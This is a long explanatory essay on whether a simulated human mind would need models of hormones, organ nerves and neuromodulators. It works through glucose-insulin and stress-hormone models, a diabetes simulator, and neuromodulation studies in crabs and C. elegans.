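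The answer is less clear for neuromodulators and neuropeptides. They vary from one part of the brain to another and from moment to moment, so a single number for the whole brain can't describe them. But they are slower and less precise than synaptic signals. Coefficient Giving describes neuropeptides that may drift for minutes and act on cells hundreds of micrometres away. It cites the neuroscientists Leng and Ludwig, who call them "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. Neuropeptide signals are also rarer. In one well-studied part of the pituitary, a nerve ending may fire about 400 times before it releases a single packet of neuropeptide.

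If the brain is divided into 1.4 million cubes, each one millimetre across, and 100 of these chemicals vary independently in every cube, with 32 possible levels each that change once a second, the chemicals carry roughly 700 million bits per second. That is about a hundredth of what the neurons carry and tens of millions of times what the hormones carry. This estimate is much less certain than the one for hormones. With cubes a tenth of a millimetre across, the same calculation gives 700 billion bits per second, which is more than the neurons carry. That can't be right, because neurons release these chemicals when they fire, and the chemicals can't carry more information about the brain's activity than the firing does. The chemical levels in neighbouring cubes must therefore mostly rise and fall together, rather than vary independently.

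A simulated body would not have to supply most of this, because the brain makes these chemicals itself. That helps Kurzweil's case, but the brain model would then have to include them, which would make the brain harder to simulate.

### The nerves from the organs

Bradbury's reply to Osborn listed things besides hormones that a simulated brain would need from a body, including oxygen, glucose, heart rate and a sense of temperature. The brain gets some of this information through nerves, so a count of hormones leaves it out. The best known of these nerves are the two vagus nerves, which connect the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut.

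In *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure*, Havton, Biscola and colleagues (2021) used electron microscopes to count fibres in vagus nerve samples from organ donors. Earlier studies had mostly used light microscopes, which can't pick out the thin, uninsulated fibres that make up most of the nerve. The 2021 study found an average of about 112,000 fibres in each vagus nerve at the neck and about 83,000 in each of its main branches in the abdomen. *A Review of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Disease* reports that about 80% of the nerve's fibres carry signals towards the brain. The two nerves together would then have about 180,000 fibres carrying signals to the brain, though some of these come from the throat rather than the internal organs.

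If each fibre carries one bit per second, the vagus nerves carry about 180,000 bits per second, more than 20,000 times as much as the hormones. This estimate is probably too high because many fibres must respond to the same breath or heartbeat, though it leaves out the nerves that reach the brain through the spinal cord. Even if 99% of the vagal signal were repetition, the vagus nerves would still carry more than 200 times as much information as the hormones.

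| Signal | Assumptions | Bits per second | Would a simulated body supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones in the blood | 100 hormones, 32 levels, one change a minute | 8 | Mostly |
| Vagus nerves, towards the brain | 180,000 fibres, one bit a second each | 180,000 | Yes |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides in the brain | 100 chemicals, 1.4 million places, 32 levels, one change a second | 700 million | Mostly not |
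| Spikes, passed on by neurotransmitters at chemical synapses | 86 billion neurons, one bit a second each | 86 billion | No |

The fibre counts also bear on whether a standard set of organs could serve almost anyone. Havton and colleagues' estimates for the nerve at the neck ranged from 42,000 fibres in one donor to 173,000 in another. They had only seven samples at that site, from both sides of the neck, and extrapolated each total from a small region, so some of the spread may be error. If the differences are real, engineers would have to fit the standard organs to the nerves each brain had developed with.

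A computer could easily handle all the signals from the organs. Together, the hormones and vagus nerves need about as much capacity as a compressed music stream. The senses need far more. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human sensory systems gather data at a gigabit per second or more, so a full simulated body would need a lot of bandwidth. But an ordinary office network cable can carry a gigabit per second, and the hormones would add almost nothing to the load.

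### Few bits, large effects

Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour as a whole amounts to only about 10 bits per second, close to the rough figure for all the hormones in the blood. A person can still be hard to simulate despite this low rate, because a signal of a few bits can take a lot of computation to produce, as with cortisol, or to act on.

A low bit rate doesn't prove that neurons do something simple. The Coefficient Giving report gives an extreme example from cryptography. The number RSA-240 takes only about 800 bits to write down, and its prime factors take no more, but finding them took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Brains don't seem to factorise large numbers, though, and according to the report, limited inputs and outputs may still be some evidence that neurons do something fairly simple.

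The report cites the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who writes that neuromodulators can massively alter what a circuit does. It also cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who thinks that signals spread across the whole brain may be very important to a model but would add little computation. Both can be right. If a modeller knows how each type of neuron responds to cortisol, applying the rule to billions of neurons mostly means looking up one number. But the modeller must first find the rule, and cortisol's low bandwidth doesn't make that easier.

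Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, thinks the computation could also be large. He argues that most computer models of the mind wrongly ignore hormones, neurotransmitters and the proteins that work inside cells, and that this matters for understanding emotions. He counts every protein in the brain as a processor and arrives at about 10²¹ calculations per second. Kurzweil's upper estimate for simulating a personality, listed beside Thagard's in the Coefficient Giving report, is a hundred times lower. Treating every protein as a processor is a stretch, and Thagard himself hedges about it. But his argument is about what happens inside cells, so showing that few bits reach them from the blood does not refute it.

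Bradbury had conceded something similar in 1999. Neurons also signal with nitric oxide, a gas, which would be one more type of packet in his scheme. He added that anyone who deleted those packets would "certainly" have a different mind.

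## Can hormone systems be modelled?

Bradbury's packets would be small, but a program would have to calculate the hormone levels that go in them. For a simulated mind to get hungry or frightened at the right moments, the program would have to update the level of each hormone minute by minute for as long as the mind ran.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought hormone systems would be fairly easy to model. Their 2008 roadmap treats the body partly as a chemical environment that supplies the brain with nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. They say human metabolism involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and that engineers would need to map at least the ones that cross the blood-brain barrier. Most of these compounds' levels change over seconds or longer. Updating 2,500 numbers once a second takes far less computation than simulating billions of neurons, so they call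 the body's chemistry "relatively simple". Modelling how proteins act on one another as well would involve about 650,000 interactions, according to an estimate they cite. They rate body chemistry as "somewhat likely" to be necessary for an emulation, and as a problem of medium difficulty.

They also think simulating the rest of the body would be no major bottleneck. Scaling up from a simulation of 30 arm muscles, they estimate that simulating the body's 600 or so muscles would take about a hundred trillion calculations per second, roughly the peak speed of one high-end graphics card today. For hunger and eating, they think simple models of nutrients and hormones would do. But they distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or wholly like the original. Their conclusion applies to the adequate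 kind, which they think is all early emulations would need.

The figure of 2,500 also covers only the model's quantities, not the rules that connect them. Sandberg told Gizmodo that hormones take little computing power to simulate, because they change slowly and in fairly simple ways, but that "the headache is figuring out what affects their production".

### Glucose and insulin in two equations

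Blood sugar is a good test of how hard hormone systems are to model, because researchers have been modelling it for more than sixty years. *A critical review of mathematical models and data used in diabetology* traces the equations back to a simple model that Bolie proposed in 1961, but dates the real start of the field to the "minimal model" that Richard Bergman, Claudio Cobelli and their team published around 1980. According to *Dimensional analysis of MINMOD leads to definition of the disposition index*, the model was called minimal because it was the least complex one that could account for the data. The data came from a test in which people fast overnight, receive an injection of 300 milligrams of glucose per kilogram of body weight, and give blood samples for up to three hours.

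*Modeling the effect of the cephalic phase of insulin secretion* writes the model as:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*S*_G + *X*) *G* + *S*_G *G*_b + *R*_a / (*V*_G × *BW*)

d*X*/d*t* = −*p*₂ *X* + *p*₂ *S*_I (*I* − *I*_b)

*G* and *I* are the concentrations of glucose and insulin in the blood, and *G*_b and *I*_b are their baseline levels. Glucose returns to its baseline even without extra insulin, because high glucose makes tissues take up more and the liver release less. *S*_G measures how strong this tendency is. *X* is the additional effect of insulin in lowering glucose. It lags behind the insulin in the blood, and *p*₂ sets how quickly it catches up. *S*_I is insulin sensitivity, the amount of this effect that each unit of insulin eventually produces. The last term in the first equation is the rate at which glucose arrives from a meal (*R*_a), divided by the volume it spreads through, which depends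 on body weight (*BW*).

*Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* gives average human values of 0.021 per minute for *S*_G and 0.00051 per minute for *S*_I, per milliunit of insulin per litre. It also gives 70 milliunits per litre as an average rise in insulin after someone takes in carbohydrate. Suppose that an injection has just raised glucose from a baseline of 90 milligrams per decilitre to 200, that insulin jumps by 70 and stays there, and that *p*₂ is 0.03 per minute. (The glucose levels and *p*₂ are assumptions for the example.)

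At first *X* is zero, so glucose falls at 0.021 × (200 − 90), or 2.3 milligrams per decilitre per minute. After five minutes it is down to about 188. By then *X* has grown to 0.0054, which adds 0.0054 × 188, or 1.0, to the rate of fall. Repeating the calculation every five minutes gives:

| Minutes | Insulin's pull, *X* | Glucose | Glucose if insulin had stayed at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
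| 5 | 0.0054 | 188 | 188 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 173 | 178 |
| 15 | 0.0138 | 156 | 169 |
| 20 | 0.0171 | 138 | 161 |
| 30 | 0.0222 | 106 | 147 |

Insulin makes no difference for the first five minutes but a large difference by the thirtieth. Shorter time steps would change the numbers slightly, but a cheap calculator could do the calculations in real time.

If the program kept insulin at 70 above baseline, glucose would eventually settle at about 33, which in a person is a medical emergency. A real pancreas prevents this by releasing less insulin as glucose falls. The two equations don't model the pancreas, because Bergman's team took the insulin levels from the blood samples. A simulated body has no blood samples, so it also needs a model of insulin release, and that model needs input from the brain. In the cephalic phase, for example, the pancreas starts to release insulin at the sight or taste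 of food, before any of the meal's glucose reaches the blood.

The minimal model also leaves out glucagon, the hormone that raises blood sugar when it drops too low. *Modelling the effects of glucagon during glucose tolerance testing* adds equations for it. These additions aren't conceptually difficult, but the model grows with each new situation it has to cover.

### A simulator that replaced animal trials

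Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova, including Cobelli, used a larger model of this kind to simulate people with type 1 diabetes so they could test the artificial pancreas, a program that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted their simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such programs. According to the University of Virginia, the FDA then let the team test an artificial pancreas in humans based on computer simulations alone, which cut the development time from several years to six months.

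The simulator came with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The team created them by sampling the model's parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026). *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day of one patient's life takes under two seconds.

This is the best evidence that a model of one hormone system can be good enough to rely on, but the FDA accepted the simulator for a narrow purpose. *Diabetes Technology* warns that a control program that works well in simulation may not work well in people, and describes the simulator as a way to check stability, try out extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Type 1 diabetes is also easier to model in one respect, because patients make little or no insulin. Nearly all of it comes from a pump or syringe, so the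 modeller knows the dose.

Even so, the simulator had gaps that took years to find and fix. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that patients in clinical trials of the artificial pancreas got low blood sugar much more often than virtual patients in the 2008 version. By then, the team had produced a new version that added glucagon and changed how insulin acts when glucose is low. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) describe it in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

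*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) points out that both versions still ignored the time of day. A virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and at dinner had the same glucose curve afterwards. In real patients, insulin sensitivity seemed to be lower at breakfast, though Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2015), in *Circadian Variability of Insulin Sensitivity*, report that the difference was not statistically significant in their small sample. About ten years after the original single-meal simulator, a later version added daily rhythms. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, say that this extended the simulator's validity from a single meal to a single day.

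One diabetes simulator still did not include exercise in 2022, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Resalat and colleagues had already built a separate simulator that does, using data from 20 patients, in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019).

A simulated mind would depend more on its body model than an artificial pancreas does. Once the pump is attached to a patient, a sensor keeps measuring the patient's actual glucose level, so the program can correct for the simulator's errors. A simulated mind would have no living body to measure. If the body model calculated too low a glucose level after a long simulated walk, the brain model would receive that wrong number.

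### Stress hormones over minutes and months

The chain behind the frightened pedestrian's cortisol is another well-studied system. Karin, Raz and colleagues (2020), in *A new model for the HPA axis explains dysregulation of stress hormones*, start from the standard equations for it, where *x*₁ is CRH from the hypothalamus, *x*₂ is ACTH from the pituitary and *x*₃ is cortisol from the adrenal glands:

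d*x*₁/d*t* = *k*₁ *g*₁(*x*₃) *u* − *w*₁ *x*₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = *k*₂ *g*₂(*x*₃) *x*₁ − *w*₂ *x*₂

d*x*₃/d*t* = *k*₃ *x*₂ − *w*₃ *x*₃

Each line gives the rate at which a gland adds a hormone, minus the rate at which the body removes it. The input *u* stands for stress. The functions *g*₁ and *g*₂ get smaller as cortisol rises, so cortisol slows its own production.

The delays in these equations come from how long each hormone lasts, not from an explicit delay term. The half-lives are about 4 minutes for CRH, 20 for ACTH and 80 for cortisol. If all production suddenly stopped, after 20 minutes CRH would have fallen to about 3% of its previous level and ACTH to 50%, but cortisol only to 84%.

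The standard model works over hours or days, but not over weeks. It predicts that every hormone returns to baseline within hours of the stress ending, however long the stress lasted. In people, recovery takes longer, and cortisol returns to normal before the ACTH response does. For example, pregnancy raises cortisol because the placenta secretes CRH. In one study, women three weeks after giving birth had normal cortisol but an unusually weak ACTH response to an injection of CRH. The response was normal by twelve weeks. People recovering from anorexia showed the same pattern, and people recovering from alcohol abuse showed at least the first two stages, high cortisol and then normal cortisol with a weak ACTH response.

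Karin and colleagues explain this by letting the glands change size. ACTH makes the cortisol-producing part of the adrenal glands grow, and CRH does the same for the cells in the pituitary that make ACTH. They add two equations, in which *C* is the mass of the pituitary cells and *A* is the mass of the adrenal cells:

d*C*/d*t* = *C* (*k*_C *x*₁ − *w*_C)

d*A*/d*t* = *A* (*k*_A *x*₂ − *w*_A)

The production rates *k*₂ and *k*₃ in the earlier equations now rise and fall with *C* and *A*. The cells have half-lives of roughly one week in the pituitary and two weeks in the adrenals, so the cell masses take weeks to change.

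In the new equations, the adrenal mass stops changing only when *k*_A *x*₂ equals *w*_A, so under steady stress ACTH must end up at *w*_A/*k*_A, however severe the stress is. CRH must likewise return to *w*_C/*k*_C, and only cortisol stays high. Karin and colleagues simulated three months at four times the normal stress. The glands grew for several weeks, CRH and ACTH went back to normal, and cortisol remained raised. When the stress ended, the adrenals were too large, and the pituitary cells shrank below their normal mass before recovering. For several weeks cortisol was normal but the ACTH response was weak, as in the patients.

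The patient groups were small, with between 5 and 20 people where the number is known, so the fit could be partly luck. But Karin and colleagues also tried other slow processes, including gradual changes in cortisol receptors, and none of them reproduced the pattern. Hair provides further support because it stores a record of cortisol as it grows. *Timescales of Human Hair Cortisol Dynamics* finds large swings that last about a year. The model with changing glands produces these swings from random day-to-day stress, but the standard model doesn't. The swings could also occur because some people have several bad months in a row.

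In a simulated mind, two slowly changing variables, *C* and *A*, may determine how someone recovers from a bad winter. They take almost no computing power and contain very little information, and a modeller who tested the simulated body for only a few days would not notice they were missing.

The growing glands also make the modeller's job easier. In this model, the long-run level of cortisol doesn't depend on how much hormone each gram of pituitary or adrenal tissue secretes, how fast the body clears ACTH and cortisol, or how much blood the body contains. If the modeller gets one of these wrong, the simulated glands grow or shrink to compensate. *Hormone circuit explains why most HPA drugs fail for mood disorders* (2025) uses the same mechanism to explain why most drugs aimed at this system don't lower cortisol for long, and predicts that only two of the drug targets it tested, both related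 to CRH, would work in mood disorders. For the same reason, if engineers tried to make a copy calmer by turning down its simulated adrenals' output, the effect could wear off after a few weeks unless they overrode the glands altogether.

The input *u* is harder to model. Karin and colleagues use it to represent everything that activates the system, including low blood sugar, low blood pressure, inflammation, drugs and psychological stress, but their model doesn't calculate it from these causes. A simulated mind would partly solve this, because the neurons that release CRH are in the brain. If the brain model is accurate, those neurons will respond to a frightening sight such as a lorry. But they also need inputs from the body, so the stress model has to be connected to models of glucose, circulation and the immune system.

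### Putting the organs together

Whole-body models make these connections. Most descend from a model of the circulation that the physiologist Arthur Guyton and his colleagues built as a set of linked control loops. *Thoroughly Calibrated Modular Agent-Based Model of the Human Cardiovascular and Renal Systems* calls Guyton's model revolutionary but hard to use for research, because it is complex, nobody has described it in full, and some of its assumptions are mistaken.

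Such models vary widely in size. *The Creation of Surrogate Models for Fast Estimation of Complex Model Outcomes* compares a teaching model of the circulation, which has 26 variables, with HumMod, which covers 14 organ systems and links them through blood flow, nerves and hormones. By default, HumMod represents a healthy 37-year-old man. *In silico trial of baroreflex activation therapy*, which used HumMod to simulate a treatment for high blood pressure, reports that the model accurately reproduces the body's short-term and long-term responses. If so, Sandberg and Bostrom were probably right that an adequate simulated body doesn't need to include 650,000 protein interactions.

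But a model that is accurate about blood pressure may still be wrong about hormones that affect mood. Some of HumMod's rules come from animal studies, including its responses to one heart hormone, which was tested in dogs and rats, and the effects of the nerves to the kidneys. Physiologists can run experiments on animals that they can't run on people, so the parts of a model that cover extreme conditions will often rest on data from other species. The diabetes simulator was inaccurate at low glucose, a range where experiments on patients are dangerous.

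The need to model immune signals and gut microbes is even less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom list immune signals only as a possibility, but inflammation can activate the stress system. Whether a simulated body would need immune organs such as the spleen depends on how much the immune system matters to the mind. Gizmodo reports that the neuroscientist John Cryan suspects the gut's roughly 100 trillion bacteria influence the brain through nerves, hormones and the immune system. Sandberg replied that this was largely a matter of collecting enough data, and that the microbes might be irrelevant, though nobody could know without experimenting.

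Engineers may be able to avoid modelling changes in some of these signals. A simulated body need not get infections, so if a healthy person's immune signals stay fairly constant, engineers could hold them at their usual values and lose little, unless they wanted the copy to be able to feel run down. Holding insulin or cortisol constant would work much less well, because their levels have to change.

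Nobody has yet connected a realistic body of this kind to a realistic brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that linking brain models consistently to bodies and interactive environments is not yet standard practice even for small animals.

### A standard body or the original one

HumMod's 37-year-old man and the diabetes simulator's 300 patients don't represent specific real people. Giving a simulated mind a body like theirs is much easier than copying the body in which the original brain developed.

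A physiological digital twin is a model that researchers fit to one patient and update with that patient's data, so that doctors can try out treatments on it. Resalat and colleagues made virtual twins of their 20 real patients and compared how much time each twin and its patient spent in the target glucose range. This test is useful for diabetes care but fairly easy to pass, since a twin could match its patient's total hours in range but at the wrong times of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* still calls the Virginia and Padova simulator, which uses invented patients, the gold standard for testing artificial pancreas programs.

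Models of a particular person are hard to build because they need so many measurements. To fit a version of the minimal model to individuals, *An Analysis of Glucose Effectiveness* used 12 to 30 blood samples from each person, taken over three to six hours, and that model has only a handful of parameters for a single hormone system. A model with 14 organ systems has far more parameters, many of which are impossible to measure in a living person. *Virtual Patients and Sensitivity Analysis of the Guyton Model* says that researchers first need a much better quantitative understanding of how genes and environment make bodies differ. Someone would also have to collect the data while the person was alive, because a scan of a preserved brain can't show how the person's liver responded to insulin.

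People differ a lot. In a 2022 presentation by Cobelli, the simulator's virtual adults need from 21 to 98 units of insulin a day. In the worked example above, halving insulin sensitivity leaves glucose at about 125 after half an hour instead of 106.

Two people with quite different organs can still supply their brains with similar blood, because homeostasis compensates for the differences. In a healthy person with low insulin sensitivity, for example, the pancreas releases more insulin, and glucose ends up close to normal. Karin and colleagues note that the insulin-producing tissue can grow to compensate, much as the adrenals do. This is a better argument for a standard body than any Kurzweil offered, and it suggests that a copy with an average pancreas would get hungry at roughly the right times.

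Average values work less well for cortisol. In Karin and colleagues' model, a person's long-run cortisol still depends on how much stress gets through to the hypothalamus and on a few rates that involve CRH, and gland growth doesn't correct for differences in these. A copy with average values could be slightly more or less stressed than the original for the rest of its life.

An error in the starting size of the glands would matter less. Scans and autopsies have shown enlarged adrenals in people with major depression, and the glands shrink back after recovery. If engineers gave a depressed person's brain average-sized adrenals, its stress hormones would be wrong on the first day, but the model implies that the glands would adjust over weeks or months.

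How accurate a hormone model must be depends on what the copy is for. To give a simulated mind hunger pangs and a racing heart, engineers could start with an average body and the kind of models that already exist. To preserve how quickly a particular woman calms down after an argument, they would need to model her own stress system, including how her brain's receptors respond to cortisol. Some people would rather not have their own body back. A faithful copy of someone with type 1 diabetes, for example, would need simulated insulin injections. Sandberg expects new uploads to spend a lot of time adjusting their bodies, and imagines one reporting, "I went back to having a glucose peak after virtual meals".

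## Can a brain model capture what these chemicals do to neurons?

Even if a simulated body reproduced someone's cortisol level exactly, minute by minute, the brain model would still have to calculate how that level affects billions of neurons. It would have to do the same for noradrenaline, dopamine and the neuropeptides. These signals may carry little information, but a single chemical can excite some neurons and silence others.

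### One chemical, opposite effects

The noradrenaline that the locus coeruleus releases after the lorry's horn acts on neurons from outside, by binding to receptors, which are proteins in the cell's outer membrane. Its effect depends on which kind of receptor the cell has.

Many neurons in the hippocampus have beta receptors. When noradrenaline binds to one, the receptor changes shape and switches on a G protein, a molecular relay on the inner side of the membrane. The G protein activates an enzyme that makes many copies of a small molecule called cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP spreads through the cell and activates a second enzyme, protein kinase A, which attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. This ends up closing some of the potassium channels that normally make the neuron pause after a run of spikes. The pauses get shorter, and the neuron fires more in response to the same input.

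The neurons of the locus coeruleus have alpha-2 receptors, which work through a different G protein that reduces the production of cyclic AMP and opens another type of potassium channel. This makes the cell harder to excite. Noradrenaline therefore inhibits the neurons that release it, even though it excites neurons in the hippocampus.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Large brain simulations often use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs while some of the charge leaks away:

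*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *R* *I*

*V* is how far the cell's voltage has risen above its resting level, *I* is the input current, *R* is the membrane's resistance to leaks, and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage responds. When *V* reaches a threshold *θ*, the neuron fires and *V* drops back to zero. With a steady input, the time between spikes is:

*T* = *τ* ln(*RI* / (*RI* − *θ*))

If the threshold is 20 millivolts, *τ* is 20 milliseconds, and the input makes *RI* equal to 25 millivolts, the neuron fires every 32 milliseconds, or about 31 times a second. If the input current stays the same but a neuromodulator closes some channels and raises *R* by 25%, *τ* also rises by 25%, and the neuron fires about 39 times a second. If the neuromodulator instead opens channels and lowers *R* by 25%, the same current raises the voltage to just under 19 millivolts, and the neuron never fires.

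Multiplying *R* by 1.25 or 0.75 takes almost no computing power. Finding out which cells need which number is harder, and one number per cell may not be enough. *Dopamine*, a review of how that chemical affects movement circuits, reports that in one small circuit in crabs and lobsters, dopamine changes at least four kinds of ion current, as well as the strength of synapses and the part of the nerve fibre where spikes begin.

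These effects also occur on different timescales. A fast neurotransmitter opens a channel directly, and the effect is usually over within milliseconds. A cascade inside the cell takes longer to start and can continue for seconds or minutes after the chemical has gone. If the signal is strong or repeated, protein kinase A can activate proteins in the cell's nucleus that switch genes on. Over the following hours the cell makes new proteins, possibly including channels and receptors, and then responds differently to the next release of noradrenaline. Cortisol reaches the genes more directly. It passes through the membrane and binds to a receptor inside the cell, and the receptor then moves to the nucleus and attaches to the DNA. To reproduce the effects of a stressful month, a model would therefore need to track some of the proteins each cell has made, as well as current hormone levels.

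A model can leave out some of this complexity. According to *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, several excitatory neuropeptides in the crab circuit have their own receptors, but the cascades from those receptors all activate the same ion current. In one type of neuron, the effects of two peptides add together at higher concentrations until the current reaches its maximum, while at lower concentrations the combined effect is smaller than the sum. A modeller could represent both peptides through that one current, with a correction for low doses.

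### Thirty neurons that run a stomach

Neuroscientists have learned a lot about neuromodulation from the crab circuit because it is small. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters, has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* gives its wiring diagram and describes the two rhythms it produces. The pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters food, repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which chews the food, takes 5 to 15 seconds per cycle. According to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, the circuit works in a dish of salt water much as it does in the animal, so experimenters can add one chemical at a time and record what changes.

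When the neuroscientist Eve Marder began her career, most of her colleagues assumed that a circuit's wiring fixed its output. *Women in Neuroscience*, a short history, credits her with discovering that the circuit in this ganglion changes its activity in direct response to neuromodulators. Researchers have since found that more than 30 substances modulate it, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* explains that some arrive as hormones in the blood, while neurons elsewhere in the nervous system release others directly into the ganglion.

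A neuromodulator can even change which rhythm a neuron takes part in. The two LPG neurons normally fire in time with the fast pyloric rhythm, because they have strong electrical connections to its pacemaker. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, experimenters add a neuropeptide called Gly¹-SIFamide and silence another neuron, which imitates the natural release of the peptide by one particular cell. The LPG neurons then alternate between short bursts in time with the fast rhythm and long bursts in time with the slow one, although their wiring is the same as before.

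Blitz (2023), in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*, warns that bathing a circuit in a neuromodulator does not always have the same effect as a neuron releasing it. A neuron usually releases several chemicals together, and feedback from the circuit affects when it does so. A model that represented each peptide as one concentration throughout the ganglion could therefore produce the wrong rhythm.

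The crab experiments also suggest what might happen if engineers left neuromodulators out. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, cut off the ganglion's modulatory inputs. Within 30 minutes the pyloric rhythm slowed and the neurons' timing relative to one another shifted, and both changes persisted. By analogy, clamping every neuromodulator in a simulated brain at zero could make its basic circuits run at the wrong speed, which might disrupt its thinking as well as flatten its mood.

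A ganglion of thirty neurons may exaggerate the problem. Most of its neuron types have only one to five members, so a change in a single cell can alter the whole rhythm. A human brain has large populations of similar neurons, so small errors in individual cells may average out. Neuromodulators also seem to make individual crabs' circuits more alike, according to two of these papers. If the same is true in people, an emulation with the right neuromodulators could tolerate some errors in its neurons that might be more obvious without them.

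### The worm's wireless network

Neuroscientists now have two maps of what the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* leaves out. The first covers neuropeptides, which can drift from one neuron to another without a synapse.

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues combined three kinds of data to work out which of the worm's 302 neurons could signal to which others through neuropeptides. Laboratory tests had shown which peptides activate which receptors, and the team kept 92 pairings that worked at reasonably low concentrations. Gene-expression data showed which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. The team then used the position of every neuron, taken from electron microscope images, to rule out signals that would have to travel too far.

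Even when limited to peptides travelling between neurons with branches in the same nerve bundle, the map contained roughly 31,000 possible peptide connections, or 34% of all the connections that could exist between neurons. Synapses account for about 2,300, or 2.5%. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both kinds of connection, so a modeller who started from the wiring diagram would miss about 95% of the peptide connections. One pair of neurons has 18 different peptide pairings.

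Some neurons would be almost isolated without these peptide connections. A pair called the CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but the worm dies if researchers destroy them. In the peptide map, they have strong connections with the rest of the nervous system in both directions. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, have many synapses with one another but very few with neurons outside the pharynx. Every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its peptide connections from outside the pharynx. In a simulation based only on synapses, the rest of the nervous system would have little influence on how the worm eats.

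A peptide's effect can also depend on how long neurons release it. When touch-sensitive neurons release the peptide FLP-20 briefly, the worm becomes more alert for a short time. When the same neurons release it continuously in worms that can't sense touch, it causes long-term changes in the circuits for smell.

The map shows only where peptide signals could travel. A neuron may make a peptide but seldom release enough to affect a cell some distance away. The map could also be missing connections, since nobody has yet found the peptides that activate many of the worm's receptors. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues expect the real network to be denser.

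The second map measures signals directly. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they switched on one neuron at a time for up to half a second, then watched the other neurons in the head for 30 seconds. They tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

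They then compared these responses with the predictions of a computer model built from the wiring diagram. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall match was poor, scoring below zero on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs with almost no predicted response reacted strongly.

Neuropeptides explain part of the mismatch. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, but switching it on affected many other cells. The model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to RID, but they responded clearly in normal worms. Their responses were weaker or absent in mutants that can't properly release neuropeptides, dopamine or serotonin. Randi and colleagues searched for other pairs in which one neuron responded to the other in normal worms but reliably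 failed to in mutants, and found 53 that may communicate without any wiring. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second, about as fast as signals through the wiring.

Fifty-three pairs is far fewer than Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues' 31,000 possible connections. The strict test would have missed any pair that communicates through both peptides and synapses, and a 30-second recording can't show slow changes in how excitable a neuron is. But most of the possible peptide connections may also do little at any given moment. If so, a modeller could leave out many of them, provided someone could identify which ones.

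The missing chemistry can't be the whole explanation either, because the wiring-based model also predicted the mutants' responses poorly, though better than those of normal worms. The match stayed poor even when Randi and colleagues let a program choose the best possible strength for each wired connection and whether it excited or inhibited. Some of the problem may lie in the model's assumptions or in the worms themselves. The team had to immobilise the worms, which were already less active than normal ones. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as unresolved.

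It is unclear how far this applies to people. The worm is about a millimetre long, so a peptide can drift across its head quickly. Randi and colleagues note that a mammal's brain size might limit how fast and how far such signals travel. Human neurons also release neuropeptides and have receptors for them, so a synapse map would be incomplete for a person too, but the missing signals may be slower and more local.

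### What a brain scan leaves out

A human emulation would need information about receptors, but scanning projects mostly use electron microscopes, which show the shape of each neuron and the position of each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these images contain very little information about which neurotransmitter a neuron uses, which receptors its synapses have, or where its ion channels are. In the example above, an engineer could not tell from such a scan whether noradrenaline should raise a neuron's firing rate to 39 spikes a second or stop it from firing.

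Researchers have found ways to work around some of these gaps. In the fruit fly, they used an AI program to infer each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, but this doesn't identify the receptors on the cells that receive it. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it preserves molecular labels that could mark receptors and channels. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may also become cheaper than electron microscopy for mammal brains.

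Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues got their receptor data from other worms. This works because every worm of the same sex has nearly the same set of neurons, so a receptor on one worm's RID neuron is probably on another's too. Human neurons don't match one for one between people, but an engineer could sort them into types and give each type its usual receptors. The copy would then have an average sensitivity to cortisol or dopamine rather than the original person's.

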